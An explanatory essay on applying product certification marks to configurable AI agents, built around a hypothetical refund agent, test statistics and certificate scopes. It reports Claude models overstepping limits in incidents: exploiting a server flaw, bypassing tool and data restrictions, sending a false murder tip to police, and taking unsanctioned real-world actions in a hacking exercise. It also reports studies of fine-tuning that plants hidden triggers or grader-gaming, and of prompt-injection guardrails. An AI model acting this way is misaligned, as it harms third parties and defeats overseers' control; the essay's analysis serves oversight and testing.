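# Can product safety certification marks work for configurable general-purpose AI models?

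## How product certification works and why a configurable model is different

A product certification mark, such as the letters UL in a circle, is a sign that a manufacturer may put on a product while the product has a valid certificate from an independent certification body. The certification body tests samples against a published standard before it issues the certificate, then checks that the factory keeps making the same product. Shoppers rely on the mark because they cannot test a kettle's insulation themselves. According to ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certification bodies, certification aims to give all interested parties confidence that a product fulfils specified requirements (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2012).

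A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies build it into many products. UL Solutions, the American testing company behind the UL mark, now offers a mark for AI products, which is attractive because few buyers can test an AI system themselves. But the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the system to use) can rewrite the model's instructions, train it further, connect it to other software and let it spend more money, while a kettle's owner can make no comparable changes. How much these changes matter depends on the assumptions behind each step of certification.

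### A kettle from application to mark

Suppose a maker of electric kettles wants the UL mark for the American market. According to UL Solutions' *UL Certification Process* (2023), the sales department first settles the scope of the certificate, meaning which model or family of models, which product category and which standards it will cover. The standard for a kettle is UL 1082, UL Standards & Engagement's *Household Electric Coffee Makers and Brewing-Type Appliances*, which applies to appliances rated at 120 volts or less in ordinary locations and excludes anything for outdoor use. The IEC's international counterpart (2024) covers household kettles of up to 10 litres and 250 volts.

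The maker sends in samples, schematics and a list of materials. An engineer called the project handler analyses how the kettle is built, a project reviewer checks that analysis, and a laboratory runs the tests. The laboratory may belong to UL Solutions or to the maker, in which case UL staff may supervise or attend. UL (2009), an edition of UL 1082 that has since been replaced, listed tests of normal operating temperature, current leakage after exposure to moisture, how firmly the handle holds, and abnormal operation. It also listed electrical checks for the maker's production line.

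After a kettle passes its tests, the project reviewer goes through a final check with the maker and sends a notice of authorisation, and then an inspector visits the factory. Under UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), the maker may use the mark only under contract, and only on kettles that it makes and ships after passing this initial production inspection. According to UL Solutions' *Follow-Up Services*, the visit is meant to confirm that the manufactured product "is the same (or meets the requirements)" as the one UL assessed. Inspectors also compare components and materials with their written description.

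Inspections continue for as long as the certification does. After the first one, UL's inspectors arrive unannounced and check a random sample from the production line. If the kettle or its manufacturing process departs from the requirements, the inspector issues a variation notice. A manufacturer that needs to change the kettle's construction submits the change to UL Solutions. If someone rebuilds or refurbishes a used kettle for resale, it gets no new mark unless UL's written procedure for that product specifically allows one. The manufacturer remains responsible for compliance throughout.

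### What certification bodies and schemes have to do

UL's routine is one version of a general pattern. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17065:2012 Working Document* (2024), a checklist that an accreditation body uses for its assessments, covers the standard clause by clause, and much of it concerns independence. A certification body may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or sell consultancy to its clients. It must hold insurance or reserves against the liabilities its work creates. People who took no part in the evaluation must review the results and make the certification decision, though one person may do both. Certifiers apply this separation strictly. European Accreditation's *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019) addresses whether a person who only observed an audit may later review it, and the answer depends on what the observer did.

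ISO/IEC 17065 also requires the certification body to define the scope of certification before it starts, and to decline work for which it lacks the competence. A body competent only to assess kettles would have to decline an application for an AI agent. The certificate must identify the client, the scope, the date and any expiry date. The client must report, without delay, changes that may affect its ability to meet the requirements, and the certification body then decides whether to evaluate again. If a mark continues to be used on a type of product, the body must carry out periodic surveillance of marked products. When the body suspends or withdraws a certificate, it must amend its public listings and the permission to use the mark so that nothing suggests the product is still certified, and the client must stop advertising the product as certified.

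ISO/IEC 17065 leaves open the content of each certification scheme, meaning the rules that describe the products, identify the requirements and lay down the method of assessment. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO, 2025) recommends how to write these rules but imposes no requirements. The matters it lists for a scheme's rules include how far a product may change before someone must assess the change. It also allows continuous surveillance through automated monitoring, which would suit software better than factory visits do. The draft does not limit certification to products that stay the same, but anyone writing a scheme for AI agents would have to decide how much change to permit without assessment, which is much harder for an agent than for a kettle.

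The same draft sorts product schemes by what happens after the first certificate. In type 1a, the certification body examines samples and certifies the product type, but the certificate doesn't cover units made later. Type 1b covers one whole batch. Types 2 to 5 add surveillance, in which the body examines further samples from the market, the factory or both. All of these except type 2 also include an assessment of production or an audit of the maker's management system. Type 6 is for services and processes. The maker may use a mark only if the scheme certifies a batch or includes surveillance. If a laboratory evaluated an AI model once, before release, and issued a certificate on that basis, the scheme would be type 1a, and the developer would have no right to a mark under the draft's classification.

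Both documents are being revised. The new ISO 17067 had reached the final-draft stage by mid-2026. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published the final draft of a new 17065 in August 2026 and took comments until 28 October.

Certification bodies are themselves checked through accreditation, which is formal recognition by a higher authority that they are competent and impartial. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from two European standards organisations, arranges the system in five levels, with the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1 and the product or organisation under assessment at level 5. In the United States, the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires certain products used at work to be certified by a laboratory it recognises, such as UL.

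### Marks, declarations and management-system certificates

ISO reserves the word "certification" for a statement by a third party, independent of the supplier and with no interest in the product as a user. The UL mark is a certification. A statement by the supplier itself is a "declaration". Much CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU product law, is based on a declaration. EU law sets out several procedures, called modules. Under module A, the manufacturer alone ensures that its products conform, and no notified body (an assessor designated by an EU state) examines a specimen. CEN-CENELEC give radio equipment built to harmonised standards as one example. Other modules involve a notified body, so a buyer cannot tell from the letters CE alone whether an outsider examined the product. The EU AI Act extends CE marking to high-risk AI systems.

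A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation rather than a product. It covers the organisation's AI management system, which consists of the policies, objectives and processes with which it develops, provides or uses AI. In ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) sets the rules for the bodies that audit these systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. The certification body may not also advise its client on managing AI. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a company that advertises its chatbot as "ISO 42001 certified" is claiming more than its certificate allows.

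The audit can still help with product certification, because a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 may reuse its results instead of repeating the work. But a company with good procedures for handling risk can still release a bad agent, so an auditor who has checked those procedures doesn't yet know whether a particular agent pays out refunds correctly.

### The two premises behind a mark

UL-style certification depends on two premises, which fail in different ways. The *sample premise* is that the units tested in the laboratory represent the units on sale. The *use premise* is that buyers use the product roughly as the laboratory did.

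The rules state the sample premise almost word for word. ISO's draft describes type 1a samples as "representative of subsequent production items", and EU type examination uses a specimen "representative of the production envisaged". Without the premise, a laboratory that tested three kettles would learn nothing about the next million. Factory inspections, component checks and the duty to report changes all exist to keep the premise true.

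Standards seldom state their assumptions about how a product will be used, but UL 1082 relies on them when it limits its scope to 120 volts, ordinary locations and indoor use. These assumptions allow for some misuse. Laboratories test abnormal as well as normal operation, so a kettle that passes can survive some carelessness. This testing is practical because people misuse kettles in a fairly small number of known ways.

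Software was hard to certify this way well before general-purpose models existed. Copies of a program are identical, so sampling units is trivial, but a laboratory can test only a tiny share of the inputs the program will receive. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies under the older EU medical device directives expected makers of software devices to submit to full quality assurance, on the grounds that nobody can test software exhaustively and the only way to be sure of it is to assess how the maker develops it and monitors it after sale. Current law no longer requires this, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of such devices that chooses type examination and production checks instead.

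Unlike medical software, general-purpose models have no defined job. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares them with AI built for a single task, such as scoring loan applications. Evaluators of a single-task system know what it is meant to do, can define the inputs it will receive, and can compare its outputs with known outcomes in data held back from training. For a general-purpose model, evaluators fall back on tests of broad capabilities, which Wang and colleagues say often have only a tenuous connection with performance on real tasks. They conclude that the model is a poor target for regulation and that rules should address its uses.

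A certifier would naturally respond by certifying a deployed agent instead of the bare model. An agent that handles refunds has a specific task, so its evaluators can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This seems to be a correct but partial solution, because it gives the certifier something definite to test but does not keep the agent in the state the laboratory tested.

### The layers of a deployed system

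An agent's configuration is everything that fixes how the deployed model behaves. It comes in layers, and different people control them.

| Layer | What it is | Who usually controls it | Premise under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that turn input into output | The model's developer, or the deployer if it runs its own copy | Sample premise, when the developer updates the model |
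| Fine-tuning | Further training on additional data, which changes the weights | The deployer, or a supplier working for it | Sample premise |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message | The deployer, or the firm that sells the finished agent | Either, depending on scope |
| Data sources | Documents and databases that the model reads as it works | The deployer, and whoever writes the documents | Use premise |
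| Tools | Other software that the model can operate, such as a payment system | The deployer and the tools' suppliers | Use premise |
| Permissions | Limits on what the model may do with its tools | The deployer | Use premise |

Safeguards, such as filters on what goes in and comes out, can sit with the developer or the deployer.

Model weights are more consistent than kettles, because every copy of a given version exactly matches the tested one, while the quality of kettles can slip during manufacturing. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers and replaces it with a newer version, the deployer has a different product without having changed anything.

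Fine-tuning more directly challenges the premise that a tested sample represents the product in use. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer may not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose. An inspector can visit the factory where a kettle is made, but the last stage of making a model may happen after the sale, at many customers' premises.

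Data sources, tools and permissions mostly affect the use premise. They determine what the model reads and what its mistakes can affect, and the deployer can change them in an afternoon. Data sources also change without any decision by the deployer, for example when a supplier edits a web page or a customer writes an odd complaint.

The system prompt is harder to classify as part of the product or part of its use. A kettle is a finished product when it leaves the factory, and what happens afterward is use. For an AI system, the division depends on what the certificate covers. A new system prompt is a new use of the same product if the certificate covers only the model, but it makes a different product if the certificate covers the whole agent. The same is true, in principle, of tools and permissions, so the table's last column follows the ordinary way of speaking, in which the model is the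 product and the rest is what people do with it.

### A refund agent in three variants

Suppose a retailer deploys a customer-service agent, built on a general-purpose model, that can look up orders and issue refunds of up to $100.

**Variant A** is the agent as the certification body tested it. The model's version is fixed, the agent can read order records, and its refund tool rejects any amount above $100. The agent has no other tools.

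**Variant B** keeps the same weights. The retailer raises the refund limit to $5,000 and adds a tool for sending email.

**Variant C** keeps the $100 limit and the original tools. The retailer fine-tunes the model on its own chat logs, so the weights differ from those the certification body tested.

If the product is the model, variant B satisfies the sample premise because its weights are identical to variant A's, but it breaks the use premise. One wrong refund can now cost fifty times as much, and the agent can send a customer's order details to a stranger. The laboratory could not have observed variant A doing that, because variant A had no means of sending anything. Variant C satisfies the use premise but breaks the sample premise. The retailer uses the agent as before, and no single refund can exceed $100, but a different model makes the decisions. If staff in the old chats often bent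 the rules for angry customers, the fine-tuned model might have picked up the habit, though it might equally have become better at the job.

A customer chatting with the agent could not easily tell the variants apart. The certification body couldn't either, unless it had access to the retailer's settings and training records, which is the nearest equivalent of an unannounced factory inspection. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the certification body gets access and prompt notice of changes through its contract with its client. If the client is the firm that sold the agent, the retailer that turns A into B or C has not signed such a contract.

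## How far a test result carries over to another configuration

Suppose a certification body tests variant A of the refund agent, which has the $100 limit, in 6,000 simulated conversations and finds no wrong refunds. The retailer then turns it into variant B or variant C. The result proves less about variant A than most buyers would guess, and it helps to know what it does prove before asking whether it applies to the new agent.

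### What 6,000 clean trials prove

If the agent has a chance p of issuing a wrong refund in a randomly chosen conversation, and the trials are independent, the chance of 6,000 clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^6000. That chance shrinks as p grows, falling to 5% when p is about 0.0005, or 0.05%. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.05% the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For any test of n trials without a failure, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

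A bound of 0.05% still allows up to 500 wrong refunds in a million conversations. The true number could also be zero, because a test without failures can't rule that out. To lower the bound to one in a million, the laboratory would need about three million conversations without a failure. A single failure among the 6,000 would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 0.08%. The "95%" means that the method produces a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that this particular agent is safe.

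Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the laboratory wrote 600 scripts and reworded each ten times, and the agent handles every rewording of a script in the same way, the laboratory has run only 600 independent trials and the bound is 0.5%.

The calculation also assumes that customers make the same mix of requests as the laboratory tested. If 60 of the 6,000 test conversations were about disputed deliveries and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate for disputes alone is about 4.9%. That looser bound hardly affects the overall figure while disputes make up 1% of traffic. But if a courier strike raises their share to half, then even with an unchanged agent, the test can no longer rule out an overall failure rate of about 2.4%, nearly fifty times the original bound.

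### Formal guarantees and the changes that void them

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to guardrails, which are filters that inspect what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. The guardrail in the paper is a general-purpose model with a system prompt that tells it to answer "block" or "allow". The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to calculate a guarantee that the guardrail will miss no more than a chosen share of attacks. This bound is the general formula behind the 3/n rule, and it also works when some trials fail.

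Their simpler method is to write 20 candidate system prompts, test each on examples that weren't used to write them, discard any prompt whose bound exceeds the target, and keep the remaining prompt that allows the largest number of harmless requests. Testing 20 prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each must be tested at one-twentieth of the permitted error rate. The same correction would apply to the refund agent. If its maker tried 20 versions on 6,000 conversations each and submitted one that had no failures, the corrected bound would be about 0.1%, twice the bound from that version's test alone. A certification body therefore needs to know how many versions its client tried.

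A second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts based on their results, but limits how much it learns from the examples used to certify them. For one type of attack, it found a certifiable prompt in all twelve settings that Jawad and colleagues tried, compared with eight for the simpler method. Every certified prompt then stayed within its target on fresh test data. But the targets were loose, allowing the guardrail to miss up to 10%, 20% or 30% of attacks, at 90% confidence.

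Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune small guardrail models and derive a guarantee from the same data they train on. Such a guarantee would normally be unreliable, because a model can memorise its training examples. They limit memorisation by making the learned adjustment very small. For one model with eight billion parameters, it can fit into 80 bits. The guarantee is an upper bound on the model's error rate, calculated from its errors on the data and the size of the adjustment in bits per example. With about 300,000 examples, the bounds were between 16.9% and 22.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning, whose adjustments took up 0.8 million to 28 million bits, gave no guarantee, because the bound was 100%.

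Both papers are explicit about when their guarantees lapse. Lamb and colleagues require four things to stay the same between certification and deployment:

- the weights of the model whose outputs the judge checks
- that model's decoding procedure, meaning the rules by which it picks each next word
- its system prompt
- the mix of prompts it receives

According to Jawad and colleagues, a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the model acting as judge can invalidate the certificate. After such a change, someone has to recompute the bound on a labelled sample from the new conditions. The mix can include hostile prompts, and one of their test sets contains only those, but it must stay the same.

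Most of the items on the list belong to the supervised model. If the retailer put a certified guardrail in front of the refund agent, fine-tuning the agent would void the guardrail's guarantee even though the guardrail had not changed. Certified parts therefore don't make a certified system unless the parts around them also stay the same.

Variant B is a harder case. The agent needs instructions to use an email tool, so the system prompt changes and the bound no longer applies. But suppose the retailer only raises the cap in the payment software, from $100 to $5,000. All four conditions might hold for a while, until customers start asking for larger refunds. During that time the bound would still apply, but it limits only how often the agent fails, not how severe each failure is. The most that 500 wrong refunds could cost would rise from $50,000 to $2.5 million.

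An agent may behave exactly as before even after its guarantee has lapsed. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the evidence varies with the type of configuration change.

### Fine-tuning

In 2025 Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of examples makes it misbehave on a broad range of unrelated questions. In one of the milder cases they found, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took on the persona of someone from the 19th century after fine-tuning on obsolete bird names. Similarly, fine-tuning variant C on chat logs about refunds might change how the agent behaves on other matters, which the retailer would have no reason to check.

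Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the effect of a set of training examples can depend on the other examples in the training data. In their clearest experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. A second copy, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. No training example in either set contained a German word. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

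Longer training does not explain this. When Clarke and colleagues trained on the first 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, the model still produced no German. They suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, the odd behaviour could go with either Michael or the task, and examples without Michael show that it goes with Michael.

The same thing happened with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The researchers used transcripts in which a model games the way its work is graded, each paired with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. A model trained only on those transcripts gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as a model without this training. When the transcripts made up a fifth of the training examples and ordinary answers made up the rest, the rate rose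 to 15.7% under that prompt but did not rise under a normal assistant prompt.

This is a problem for a certification body that wants to approve fine-tuning by inspecting the data. It could test a batch of examples, find no effect, and approve the batch, but the retailer could then add harmless chat logs and get a different result. Clarke and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about safety methods that audit or filter training data in isolation.

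It also limits what the 3/n rule can show. If a fine-tuned agent fails in 72% of conversations that have a certain feature, and one conversation in 10,000 has it, the overall failure rate is 72 in a million. That is well below the bound of 500 in a million from the laboratory's 6,000-trial test, which the agent would pass about two times in three. The bound would be statistically correct, but it describes the average customer. A customer whose messages have the feature would see the agent fail 72% of the time.

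The experiments are a limited guide to what would happen at ordinary retailers. The language models were small, with four or eight billion parameters, and the researchers chose the data to produce an effect. The pattern also had exceptions. In one run without any clean data, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 100,000 examples, all from the German-speaking source. The results show that fine-tuning can add a hidden behaviour and that testing part of the data can miss it, but not how often a retailer's own chat logs would add such a behaviour by accident.

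### System prompts, interfaces and the questions people ask

Jawad and colleagues directly measured the effect of changing the system prompt, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. They ran the same two OpenAI models as guardrails under several prompts and tested them against attacks, which were instructions hidden in documents that the models had to read.

| System prompt | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless inputs allowed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless inputs allowed |
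|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, not optimised | 60% | 90% | 38% | 93% |
| Written by ProTeGi | 19% | 80% | 15% | 78% |
| Written by GEPA | 33% | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| Written by MIPROv2 | 37% | 88% | 21% | 88% |
| Written by CRISP, 10% target | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| Written by CRISP, 20% target | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |

ProTeGi, GEPA and MIPROv2 are programs that search for prompts with good average performance. With its weights held fixed, GPT-4o mini missed between 2% and 60% of attacks, depending on the prompt. The prompt with the lowest figure blocked 42% of harmless inputs, which few businesses would accept. But even the more practical CRISP prompt in the last row missed less than a fifth as many attacks as the plain prompt. A retailer's edit to a refund policy would usually be smaller than the differences among these prompts, so the table probably overstates the effect of routine changes.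 However, Jawad and colleagues cite earlier findings that models acting as judges are sensitive to small edits.

With the plain prompt, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini cut the share of missed attacks from 60% to 38% on this test. On a smaller set of direct attacks, the same move raised it from 29% to 35%. That increase could be due to chance, but these figures don't support a deployer's assumption that a newer model will do at least as well on everything.

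The interface through which people reach a model can also matter, and a test of chatbots before the American midterm elections led to a dispute about this. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned researchers to put common voter questions to seven AI services, using wording taken directly from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

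McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny summarized that story in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). According to the summary, Anthropic objected that part of the research had used its API, the interface developers use to build on a model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive as a result. The testers replied that they had checked Claude's answers both through the API and on the web and found them comparable. The summary gives no figures for this check, so it is hard to say how large a difference the check could have missed.

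Two companies had raised the same objection with Proof News after an earlier election test. Its article *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that employees of Meta and Google expected the consumer versions of their chatbots to best reflect their work on voter information. Anthropic told the outlet that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

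If the companies are right, that is a reason not to certify a model through its consumer product. The refund agent's maker would use the API, so a pass on the public website would cover safeguards that the retailer might not get. If the testers are right, both accuracy and errors in voting answers carry over fairly well between the two interfaces.

Anthropic's own election tests had much better results. Anthropic gave Claude 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, and reported appropriate responses 100% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 99.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model can pass this test perfectly and still fail the voting study's, because Anthropic measured whether Claude followed its policy, declining to write election misinformation and agreeing to help with a campaign speech, whereas the voting study checked whether the registration deadline was right. Even with no failures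 in 600 prompts, the true rate of policy failures could be as high as 0.5%, and that bound holds only if the prompts were a random sample of what users ask.

Changing only the language of the questions made a large difference. Gardner reports that 32% of voting answers in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The length of the conversation also mattered. In a small test by NPR, five chatbots all declined at first to recommend candidates in New York races, so a laboratory that scored only the first reply would have passed all five. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to some of the voters NPR had invented.

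Configuration can also improve a model. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites 2024 research in which AI tools for lawyers made things up in 17% to 33% of cases, while a separate assessment found rates of 58% to 88% for general-purpose models on legal queries. Both figures are old, and the gap between them is only a rough guide because they come from different assessments. But a certifier who tested only the bare model would have greatly overestimated how often the finished product made things up.

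### Tools

Web access, like variant B's email tool, allows failures that cannot show up in a test without it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models with access to real websites exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In other cases, Claude worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, bypassed limits in its own web-fetching tool, or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

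On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips from the public. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The tip went to spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

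Claude's sentences would have been an odd piece of fiction in a chat window, but the web tool made them a false statement to the police. Anthropic's report collects cases but doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

Another incident does allow a rough estimate. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access switched on and the safeguards from Anthropic's general-release models switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. That is a small number of runs, but enough to show that the behaviour was common in that configuration. Nobody ran the same exercise with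 the safeguards on or with internet access off, so the result can't be used to predict the rate in a product with its safeguards on, or to work out how much the internet access contributed.

The institute knew which configuration it was testing, but a tester can be wrong about this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. A certification body would have the same difficulty, because its certificate would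 list the tools and permissions that the laboratory believed the agent had, and the laboratory could be wrong.

By the time it published the October report, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like customers' use of the product. A laboratory testing variant B would face the same trade-off with the email tool. If it lets the agent send real messages, strangers may receive them. A simulated mailbox is safer, but the result carries over only if the agent behaves the same way with a real one.

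### What stays the same

In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the fine-tuned models still behaved much as before on prompts without the trigger. The model that answered Michael in German did not answer anyone else in German, and the one that had learned to game its grader was no more misaligned than usual under an ordinary assistant prompt. A retailer that knew what the triggers were could find this somewhat reassuring.

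Reducing the precision of a model's numbers to save storage space may also be a mild change. Lamb and colleagues found that, on their largest test set, their most compact judges had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuned ones, and that most of this gap existed before rounding. But they rounded only the small learned adjustment, so this is weak evidence about compressing a whole model.

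A guardrail can also work under conditions its guarantee doesn't cover. The certificates of Jawad and colleagues cover single attempts, so they also tested the prompts against an attacker who could make many. MIPROv2's prompt missed 37% of single attempts and let an attack through in 80% of cases when the attacker had 40 tries. The CRISP prompt with the 10% target let an attack through in no more than 7% of cases, even with 100 tries. The strict target seems to have added some robustness beyond the guarantee, at least for this one kind of attack and one model.

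The refund cap is the most dependable property because it doesn't rely on the model. If the payment software rejects anything above $100, no system prompt or fine-tuning can produce a refund of $101, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training can't anticipate every situation a model will meet, and they set out a framework for controls that act while the model runs. A refund cap is a much cruder control of this kind, and it limits only the size of each refund. An agent could still issue fifty wrong refunds of $100. The cases in which Claude got around the limits of its own tools also suggest that the cap has to be enforced where the payment is made, with no other tool able to bypass it.

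Evidence on this is limited because the researchers chose which configurations to compare. Clarke and colleagues built their configurations to produce an effect, and Jawad and colleagues compared a handful of prompts. To learn how stable a property is in ordinary use, a laboratory could apply the 3/n rule to configurations instead of conversations. If it drew 59 deployed agents at random, tested each thoroughly and found the property in every one, it could state with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of deployed agents lack it. It would first need a list of the agents in use, including those that retailers had altered after buying them.

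## What exactly the certificate covers

A certification body could certify the refund agent's bare model, the model as a component of other products, one retailer's configured deployment, or an operating envelope, meaning a range of permitted configurations. A test of variant A could contribute to all four certificates, but the type of certificate determines what is still certified after the retailer turns the agent into variant B or C.

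### Four possible objects

A certificate for the bare model would identify one version of the weights, ideally by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It would list the tests and their results, along with the prompts and settings the laboratory used, because a model does nothing until someone gives it an input. The developer is the natural applicant, since nobody else can promise to report changes to the weights. The certificate would establish that this version achieved these results under these conditions, but would not cover how the model handles a task such as refunds.

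A component certificate would cover the same weights, but for a stated job and within stated limits, much as an electrical switch is rated for a maximum current. It might describe the model as suitable for deciding refund requests in English, provided that separate software enforces the refund limit. The developer could apply for one, and so could a company that sells fine-tuned models or guardrails. The certificate would mean that the model performs as described if whoever builds it into a product meets the conditions. The finished agent would still have no certificate of its own.

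A certificate for a configured deployment would cover one retailer's agent as it actually runs, and the retailer would have to document much more. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies AI agents, sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. According to the response, such a record might include the versions of the model and other components, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, memory, the points at which a human must approve an action, and the environment in which the agent runs.

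AIUC also sketches the evidence for a hypothetical agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the agent's tool settings, transaction limits, records of tool calls, and a test in which an assessor tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Only the retailer, or a company that runs the agent for it, controls all these settings, so one of them would have to apply for the certificate. The certificate would mean that this agent met the standard in this configuration.

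A certificate for an operating envelope would record limits instead of exact settings. AIUC defines the envelope as the goals, users, data, tools, actions and limits, among other things, within which an organisation has approved an AI system to operate. For the refund agent, the envelope might allow refunds of up to $100 and any combination of tools from a list, but fix the model version and prohibit fine-tuning and outgoing messages. A company that sells the agent to many retailers could apply once, and each retailer could then choose its own settings within the limits. The certifier would be claiming that every permitted configuration meets the standard, and a few tests would be weak evidence for such a broad claim.

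| Object of the certificate | Variant A ($100 limit) | Variant B ($5,000 limit and email) | Variant C (fine-tuned on chat logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Model certified, agent not | Model certified, agent not | Nothing certified, because the weights differ |
| Component | Model certified for this job, agent not | Model certified for this job only if its conditions allow the new limit and tool | Nothing certified, because the weights differ |
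| Configured deployment | Agent certified | Agent not certified | Agent not certified |
| Operating envelope | Agent certified | Agent certified only if the envelope includes the new limit and tool | Agent certified only if the envelope includes this fine-tuning |

A bare-model certificate covers variants A and B equally, although variant B can do far more damage. A certificate for a configured deployment excludes even harmless changes. If the retailer lowered the refund limit from $100 to $50, the agent would no longer match its certificate, even though each mistake would cost less. An envelope could allow the harmless change and exclude the dangerous one, if someone can gather the evidence for it.

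### Too many configurations to list

One way to support a claim about every permitted configuration is to test each one, which can work when there are few options. In an example from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, a product is either an operating system or a mobile device and has Bluetooth, a wireless network client or both, which makes six configurations.

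The refund agent could easily come with 20 optional tools, each of which a retailer can switch on or off. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible tool sets. At 6,000 conversations per set, the laboratory would need to run about 6.3 billion conversations. Even at ten cents each, they would cost about $630 million, and the laboratory would have to start again when the developer replaced the model. This count also leaves out system prompts, which nobody could list completely.

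Software testers can save work by covering every pair of options instead of every combination. For 20 tools, eight tool sets are enough. In the first set, every tool is off. Each tool is on in exactly four of the other seven sets, and no two tools are on in the same four. There are 35 ways to choose four sets out of seven, so each of the 20 tools can have a different four. Any two tools are on together at least once, because two groups of four chosen from seven sets must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because the two groups are different. With this method, the laboratory would need only 48,000 conversations.

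However, the shortcut reliably finds only failures that depend on one or two tools. Suppose an agent can read incoming email, look up customer records and send messages. An attacker could email it hidden instructions to look up someone's address and send it on. That attack needs all three tools, and the eight tool sets might never have all three on at once.

The laboratory could also test 59 tool sets chosen at random, as it might test 59 deployed agents. But even if all 59 passed, almost 5% of the tool sets, or about 52,000, could still fail, and a retailer might choose any of them.

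### Testing an envelope at its limits

An envelope avoids the need to test every configuration by relying on worst cases. A laboratory that certifies a family of kettles can test the one with the most powerful heating element, on the reasonable assumption that the same kettle with a weaker element won't get hotter. For the refund agent, the laboratory would set the limit to the full $100, switch on every permitted tool, and have testers try hard to make the agent misbehave. If the agent passed, the certificate would cover every configuration inside the envelope, including many that nobody had tested.

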